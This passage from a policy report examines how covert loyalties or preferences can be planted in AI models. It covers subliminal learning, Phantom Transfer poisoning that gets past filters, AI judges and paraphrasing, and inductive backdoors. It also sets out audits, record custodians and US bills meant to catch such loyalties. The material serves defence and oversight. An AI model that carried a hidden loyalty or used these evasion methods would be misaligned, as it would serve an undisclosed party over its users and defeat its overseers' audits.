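An inspector could make that comparison directly, using the same list of likely principals that an auditor uses to test the finished model. The inspector could collect every training example that mentions each person on the list and check whether one person gets noticeably more praise or less criticism than the others. Banerjee and Aarne consider this targeted search more tractable than looking for every possible kind of poison. It works only if the examples mention the principal or something connected to the principal.

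### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A model can acquire a preference from text that never mentions it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, also came to prefer owls after they trained it on those numbers. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the references in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026).

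*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from that work which helps explain the result. If the student starts from the same base model as the teacher, a small enough training step on any text the teacher generates, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Training on the teacher's arithmetic or program code could therefore also pass on a political preference.

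The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families, such as GPT-4o and Qwen. Egan and colleagues also cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt during testing differed from the one during training. But developers often train a model on text written by an earlier version of it, where the effect is strongest. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model wrote each synthetic example and treating text from the developer's own model with special care.

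Rewriting the text does not reliably remove the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a favourite animal faithfully paraphrased ordinary sentences. Training student models on the paraphrases made them more likely to prefer that animal, by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The increase was about as large when the sentences contradicted the preference, and strictly checking that the paraphrases kept the original meaning did not prevent it.

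A related problem is the inductive backdoor, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model trained on individually harmless examples can learn a broader pattern from them. According to Banerjee and Aarne, neither the condition that activates the backdoor nor the resulting behaviour has to appear in the data. An inspector could therefore read every example and find nothing wrong.

Detection may still be possible, however. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a full description of two of the datasets from that research. The judge flagged every poisoned example in both and almost no clean ones. A real inspector would not have such a description, but the result suggests that harmless-looking examples can be recognisable as a group to someone who correctly suspects what to look for.

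### Phantom Transfer and the defences against it

The same defences failed against Draganov and colleagues' own attack. A model with a favourable attitude towards a chosen target (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) wrote short, ordinary answers to general questions. The researchers removed every answer in which keyword searches or an AI judge found a sign of the target, then trained models on the rest. Those models still became favourable to the target.

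Unlike subliminal learning, this also worked between different model families. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on Reagan answers from Google's Gemma 3, named Reagan in 80% of tests that asked for its favourite person or thing of a certain kind. None of the 11 defences the researchers applied to the data consistently stopped the attack. An AI judge given an exact description of the attack flagged at most 6% of the examples for any target, and GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of tests when trained without the flagged examples. When another model had paraphrased every answer, the figure was 60%. Paraphrasing helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reducing the figure from 78% to 24%.

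The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would have noticed anything. They also measured a preference, which is much simpler than a loyalty. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president does not necessarily act in anyone's interest, and its preference is not hidden. They did produce a version whose preference appeared mainly in certain contexts, and audits of the finished model were much less able to detect it.

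The attack also needed a large share of the data. By default, Draganov and colleagues used datasets containing only poisoned examples. When they mixed in clean ones, the result depended on the percentage that was poisoned. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had found that for simple backdoors the number of poisoned documents mattered and the percentage hardly did. An outsider who slipped a few hundred documents into a huge collection would therefore probably not achieve a Phantom Transfer. The greater risk is a biased model generating most of a post-training dataset, so an inspector should pay particular attention to datasets that come from a single model.

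Researchers have also begun to change the training instead of filtering the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents liminal training, a method that reduced the transfer of unwanted traits while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn. In the same experiments, paraphrasing often failed. Freezing some of the model's layers, so that training could not change them, helped only partly and made the student learn less.

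Egan and colleagues developed a way to prevent subliminal learning that, unlike earlier ones, does not require the defender to know which trait to look for. They have the suspect teacher write several datasets on unrelated tasks, train a separate copy of the same base model on each, and compare how the weights change. Learning a skill such as programming should change the weights a lot in some copies and little in others, while a trait of the teacher should cause nearly the same small change in all of them.

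The method looks for changes that are consistent across copies, even if they are small. In simplified form, it divides the average size of each change by its variance, which measures how much the change differs between copies. Suppose three copies change by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in a direction linked to the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 units in a direction linked to a skill. The average change is five times as large for the skill, but the variance is about 0.007 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the trait scores 150 and the skill scores 0.8.

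An inspector can then exaggerate the change in the highest-scoring direction and observe how the model behaves. In the experiments, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about unrelated subjects. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of ability at the tasks.

The method always finds some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so the inspector has to judge whether the result means anything. It also requires access to the teacher and the base model, which no public summary provides. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences in a model with 7 billion weights. It is unknown whether the method would find a preference that appears only when the user is an undecided voter in a closely fought district.

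## Writing a duty that reaches the weights

Few regulators or buyers could insist on every check for every model, so they should choose checks according to how a loyalty might get into a model. The table compares five kinds of check against six routes. It assumes that competent people carry out each check and that attestation covers the system prompt as well as the weights. "Run verification" means spot checks, full repetition or cryptographic proof.

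| How the loyalty gets in | Published documents | Attested serving | Run verification | Input inspection | Model audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the prompt | Might catch: if the public copy is current | Catches: the prompt's hash changes | Misses: training is the same | Misses: the prompt is not a training input | Might catch: if auditors use the live prompt |
| Someone swaps the weights after training | Misses: the documents stay the same | Catches: the served hash is not on the list | Misses: it stops at the end of the run | Misses: it covers another model's inputs | Might catch: only by testing the live service |
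| The run includes undeclared data | Misses: nobody mentions the data | Misses: the weights have a valid hash | Catches: if the verifier repeats every step exactly; samples might miss it | Misses: inspectors never see the data | Might catch: if auditors try the right principal |
| The declared data contain poison | Misses: summaries are too general | Misses: the weights have a valid hash | Misses: the re-run matches | Might catch: crude examples are visible | Might catch: if auditors try the right principal |
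| A grader is biased | Misses: no rule makes developers describe graders | Misses: the weights have a valid hash | Misses: a declared grader gives the same scores again | Might catch: by swapping names in test answers | Might catch: if auditors try the right principal |
| Leaders control both run and records | Misses: leaders approve the documents | Might catch: unless they control the servers | Might catch: if outsiders hold the records | Might catch: if leaders can't withhold data | Might catch: needs no company records |

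Only three of the thirty cells are marked "catches", and in all three the verifier compares hashes. Most of the other checks depend on someone guessing the right principal or recognising a slanted example.

Verifying the training run and inspecting its inputs work best together. If a regulator requires both, a dishonest developer has to hide a loyalty in data that an inspector will read.

Combining two weak checks may help less than it seems. Suppose a model audit finds 40% of loyalties and data inspection finds 50%. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss 30% of loyalties (0.6 × 0.5). But auditors and inspectors may work from the same list of suspects, and neither would look for a principal who isn't on it. In the worst case, the audit finds nothing that inspection misses, and 50% of loyalties go undetected. A regulator that pays for both checks should have different people draw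 up a separate list of suspects for each.

A city government that buys a chatbot service and mainly fears a disgruntled employee at the vendor should ask for attested serving, which guards against prompt edits and swapped weights. If it distrusts the vendor's owner, it should also ask who inspected the training data. An auditor with a small budget should start with the post-training data and the graders, because people can read that data and test the graders directly.

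### When leaders control the run and its records

Executives can interfere with the evidence as well as the model. Banerjee and Aarne want them to receive particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, Enron and Theranos as precedents.

Suppose the chief executive of the company behind the imaginary assistant ordered the favouritism. The company finishes training in March, and an auditor arrives in June. The executive's staff decide what to declare, and the logs are on the company's own machines. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the staff can't pass off the records of a clean run as the real ones, because rerunning the training from those records would produce different weights. But they can claim that a storage fault destroyed two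 weeks of post-training logs, and the auditor couldn't disprove this.

To prevent this, the developer should commit to its records during training by having the training software send an outside custodian two hashes after every step, one of the new weights and one of the data batch. The custodian would notice missing records on the first day, and nobody could rewrite the history after learning what investigators wanted to see. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for 100,000 steps would take up only 6.4 megabytes.

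A hash can't restore a lost file, so the custodian also needs copies of the data and some of the checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne say that a comprehensive audit trail requires a snapshot at every training step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. As a rough estimate, if a checkpoint from which training can resume takes 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a trillion-weight model needs 12 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing 100,000 checkpoints would cost $24 million a month. Storing 1,000 would cost $240,000 a month, or about $14 million over five years. If training is exactly repeatable, 1,000 would be enough, because a verifier could recreate any step from the nearest earlier checkpoint and compare its hash with the recorded one.

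These copies would attract thieves and competitors. The developer could encrypt them and split the key among itself, the custodian and a court, so that any two of them could open the files together. The custodian couldn't read the data alone, and the developer couldn't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate.

Leaders could still send hashes from a clean run to the custodian while training the disloyal model elsewhere, but sound attestation would expose this. The law should also set a consequence for gaps in the records. If a developer can't produce the data behind a committed hash, a regulator could treat that step as undeclared training and require the developer to retrain from the last fully documented checkpoint.

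The custodian has to be independent of the suspected principal, so it can't be a government agency if the suspect is the government. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, raises this problem for the United States. Every institution now positioned to evaluate leading models belongs to the executive branch. That branch also controls export licences for AI chips, enforces antitrust law and in 2025 signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. An administration can therefore pressure developers, and it has no incentive to look for a loyalty to itself.

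The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body that the executive doesn't control. It also warns that a government could use the access it needs to verify a model to shape the model instead. A custodian that only receives copies poses less of this risk, because it can't change anything on the developer's systems.

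### Approvals, tests and purchasing

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to a training dataset or data filter, and any deployment of a new model. Logs should record who approved a deployment, what testing took place and how the model is meant to behave. Kwon and colleagues want access rules under which nobody is trusted by default, including executives. Such rules are a good defence against a lone insider but a weaker one against a chief executive if every approver reports to that executive, so at least one approver should answer to someone outside management.

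The approvers also need time to look at what they approve. The testing organisation Apollo Research reports in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) that AI agents at leading companies already generate and filter training data and supply reward signals. People review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

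If two people had to sign off on every change at that volume, their signatures would mean little. The rule could instead cover a few decisions, such as adding a dataset, changing a grader, starting a post-training run or deploying new weights. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still make the most consequential go/no-go decisions, so the rule would not require a large change.

Kwon and colleagues recommend testing the finished model for loyalty to particular principals, in situations where each principal's interests are at stake. They also want governments to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer being tested, because the tools can be compromised. They cite research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

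A law must also specify what access auditors get. In the 2025 experiment in which three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective, the team that failed could only query the model. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that most outside auditors have no more access than that.

Kwon and colleagues favour buying from several developers, as do Banerjee and Aarne, who suggest that government employees could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to check one another's work. Without this checking, buying more models could make things worse. If each of three models independently has a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty, there is a 14% chance that at least one has one, but only a 0.7% chance that two or more do. An office may notice that one model treats a politician differently if it puts the same question to all three, but it won't if it gives each department a different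 model.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* also argues that models can check each other, since loyalties in different companies' models are unlikely to be correlated. They could be, though, if one government pressed all three companies or if the same poisoned web pages got into all three training sets.

Banerjee and Aarne would put many of their protections into voluntary standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The standards would have three levels. The first would protect against attackers with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million, and the third against states that can deploy 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. The standards would include proof of which weights and system prompt a user is getting, and proof that the developer trained the model on a particular specification.

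Proof that the developer used the published specification in training would directly address the gap between the document and the model, although the developer could still have used other inputs. The security levels also rank attackers mainly by money and staff, and a chief executive needs little of either to override a control. Because the standards are voluntary, a disloyal executive could decline to adopt them unless government buyers required them in contracts.

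### Proposals that are not yet law

The main American proposals of 2026 would add disclosures and audits. Some could reach the weights if their sponsors defined these duties broadly enough.

In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a bill that Britt's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the AI Systems Transparency Act. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce its disclosure requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Companies would have to disclose information about user data, safeguards and risks (Walter, 2026, *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*). A developer could describe all three accurately without mentioning a batch of flattering examples in its post-training data.

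A House bill from March, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would have the same commission set rules for public information about training data and algorithms. That information is closer to what an inspector needs, but the public could check it no better than it can check California's and the EU's training-data summaries.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These disclosures could help an inspector identify the models that write or grade training data, but not what those models had passed on to the new model. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had also asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models.

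Two House proposals include outside checks. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, a release from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The SAFE AI Act would require frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check companies' work, and create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Its sponsors published only an outline, which Representative Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

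Like the Illinois audit, either proposal could leave the post-training data unexamined unless the law required auditors to examine it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still seeking comments on its text and could add a duty to keep training records and commit to them.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit product information to the Department of Energy before deployment, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were still pressing for a vote a year later. If "product information" included weights and training records, the department could run most of the checks in the table. But the department is part of the executive branch, so it would have the conflict of interest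 that the Foundation for American Innovation describes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing and for evaluators inside laboratories. Outside testing would have the weaknesses of any model audit. Inside evaluators could learn much more if they had the right to read post-training data and send hashes to a custodian without management's permission.

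California could also extend its own law, SB 53. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues urge the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and assess companies as it carries out the law. The same assessors could check claims about training data, but the state would first have to require companies to make them. Independent assessors may be hard to find. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

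Congress could also prevent states from acting. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections.

### What a law could require, and when

A basic duty could require a developer to be able to show that the weights it serves came from the inputs it has declared, and to let an independent auditor examine those inputs. Nobody can yet do all of this for the largest models, so a law could introduce the duty in stages.

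Developers could already do the following:

- sign and log the hash of every set of weights they serve, and publish each prompt change automatically;
- send hashes of training records to an outside custodian as training proceeds, and keep the records for at least five years;
- give an auditor confidential access to the weights, post-training data and graders;
- have a named officer sign a statement that the list of inputs is complete and that nobody chose any of them to favour an undisclosed party.

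Employees who prepare training data would know that an unlisted batch made the officer's statement false. The law should protect them if they report the batch.

The next stage needs engineering, because developers would have to attest weights and prompts on servers they don't physically control and make post-training, including reinforcement learning, exactly repeatable. Both capabilities exist in part, but not together at the scale of a leading service. A law could set a deadline of, say, two years and let the regulator extend it if no supplier could meet the requirement. Post-training should come first because it shapes the model's behavior most directly.

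More research is needed on how to find disguised preferences in training data, find narrow loyalties in finished models, and prove cryptographically how the largest training runs were carried out. A law that required these checks now would encourage auditors to certify what they can't yet reliably verify. Legislators could instead fund the research and require auditors to measure how often their methods work.

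Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI developers' systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first, two or three more would join in the second year, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for large federal contractors. The teams would run attacks on the training process in isolated test systems.

A regulator could use the same exercises to test auditors on a mix of clean models and models with planted loyalties. If the auditors found 12 of 20 planted loyalties, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be 39% to 78%. The clean models would show how often the auditors reported a loyalty that wasn't there.

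### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

A full set of checks would be expensive. Repeating a $500 million training run would cost about as much again, while re-running 2% of it would cost about $10 million. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption. This expense and delay are good reasons to limit the duty to the largest companies and to start with hashes and record-keeping. Record-keeping is urgent because a later law can't recover data that a company has already deleted.

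Developers can also object that auditors and custodians would see their secrets, and that each additional person with access could steal the weights or leak the data filters. A regulator could keep inspections on the developer's premises and divide the work so that few people see everything. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that when a company separates the teams that build its data filters, productivity falls and power concentrates in the few people who understand the whole system.

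A government could also misuse the duty to influence what models say. Banerjee and Aarne expect disputes over what counts as neutral, and warn that official assessments of bias can easily become politicised. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional. An agency that certified models as free of hidden loyalties could put similar pressure on AI companies. It would have less room to do so if the law required developers to answer factual questions about which data and graders they used and who approved them.

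A certificate might also make buyers careless. The foundation suggests that independent audits would let a company truthfully tell officials that it could not insert a backdoor without detection. Present methods do not justify that claim, since a loyalty trained in through disguised data might get past both inspectors and auditors. An accurate certificate would claim less, for example that the served weights match the audited ones, that the verifier re-ran 2% of post-training, and that the auditors' tests found 12 of 20 planted loyalties. Those figures would give a buyer good reason to keep monitoring the model and to limit what it can do without human approval.
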